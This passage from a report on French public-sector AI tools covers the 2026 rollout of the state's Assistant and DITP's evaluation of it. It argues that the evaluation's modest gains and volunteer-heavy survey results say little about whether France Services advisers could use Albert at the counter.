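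On 16 June 2026 the government opened several AI tools, including the Assistant, to state employees. In *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, Imperatrice (2026) interviewed David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, about the rollout and reported that the state was barring staff from services such as ChatGPT to protect sensitive data. The rollout came with a wider plan, "Notre IA" ("Our AI"), which Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026) presented as an attempt to modernise the administration and reduce its dependence on large technology companies.

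The Assistant has had a published evaluation, whereas no published evaluation of Albert France Services is visible. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) covers testers in the finance and justice ministries. DITP's behavioural-science team worked with DINUM and researchers from three laboratories. They sent six questionnaires, held 19 interviews and ran three focus groups with 33 participants in all.

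The focus groups included a small experiment. Participants replied to a chain of emails and summarised a six-page document. One group had the Assistant for the summary only, and the other for the email only. Two independent markers then graded the results out of 20 against a fixed list of criteria:

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
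| Summarising a document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The gains were modest, with about two and a half minutes saved on the email and five on the summary, and roughly one extra mark for each. DITP warned that the groups were small, the participants had volunteered and the setting only partly resembled their work. It also warned against generalising the results to all public servants.

The questionnaire results were more positive. Among testers, 75% found the Assistant useful for their job, 65% would recommend it to a colleague and 66% thought it saved them time, but 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. Lack of trust in the answers was the most common obstacle to using it, and in the final questionnaire 76% of finance ministry respondents named possible errors as a risk.

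These percentages probably make the tool look somewhat better than it was. The first finance ministry questionnaire drew 1,359 replies and the last only 465, and people who had lost interest were presumably less likely to answer. The last questionnaire went out in June, the month of the national launch, so the government must have had little time to study the full results before opening the tool to everyone.

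### Why these results say little about the counters

The testers were very different from France Services advisers. In the sample, 86% belonged to category A, the top tier of the French civil service, and 35% were managers. Most had used AI before. An adviser at a municipal counter has a different job, often has different training, and does much of the work while a member of the public waits.

The tasks differed too. DITP classed 71% of uses of the Assistant as producing something, such as a draft or a summary, and 28% as asking for information or advice. Advisers mainly wanted Albert for information or advice. A wrong pension rule is harder for an adviser to spot than a clumsy email is for an official, who usually knows what the email should say and can rewrite it. The markers in the focus groups graded the quality of short pieces of writing, so their marks don't measure how often the Assistant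 would get a benefit rule right.

The figures on frequency are easier to compare, and they make the low use in Haute-Garonne look less unusual. Half of the finance ministry respondents used the Assistant at least once a week, which DITP considered good take-up. By that measure, an adviser who asked Albert a few questions each week would have been a regular user. Whether use counts as low therefore depends partly on what was expected, although the two groups worked in different conditions and advisers have reason to look things up far more often than a few times a week.

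In the last questionnaire, 46% of finance ministry respondents cited the loss of knowledge or skills as a risk. The advisers in Haute-Garonne had also worried about losing their research skills. DITP listed other drawbacks of using AI that appear later, including the extra work of checking its output. One manager said the Assistant saved no time overall, because everything still had to be checked.

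### Can France Services advisers use the Assistant?

It is unclear whether advisers can use the Assistant. The government opened it to state employees, which most advisers are not. Some advisers may have access through their employer, but no known rule covers the whole network.

Local authorities can also get shared digital tools through the *Suite territoriale*, which ANCT launched in April 2026 (ANCT, 2026). Public digital-service operators deploy these tools to their member authorities. Even if the suite came to include an AI assistant, counters run by associations might not get it. Advisers doing the same job in neighbouring towns could therefore have different software, depending on who employs them.

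Cost may also slow any extension. In October 2026, La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that the government was considering limits on public servants' use of AI, because paying by the token was driving up bills, and had asked DINUM to draw up rules urgently. Adding thousands of advisers whom the state does not employ would be hard to defend while it is considering such limits.

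The government still wants AI at public-service counters, but for a different purpose. DITP (2026) announced in January that the minister wanted a rapid, large-scale rollout of speech-to-text tools, including at the counter. These could save advisers some typing and leave more time for visitors but, unlike Albert, they would not look up rules.

### DINUM's own future

In June 2026, FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* reported that DINUM would become ARIANE, an authority for AI and the state's digital affairs, and that Walter Arnaud had been appointed to lead the directorate. No legal text creating the authority has been found. DINUM's website still used the old name in September, as did La Lettre in October. Also in September, ministers signed the *Pacte Numérique et IA* with the French software industry to speed up the state's use of sovereign products.
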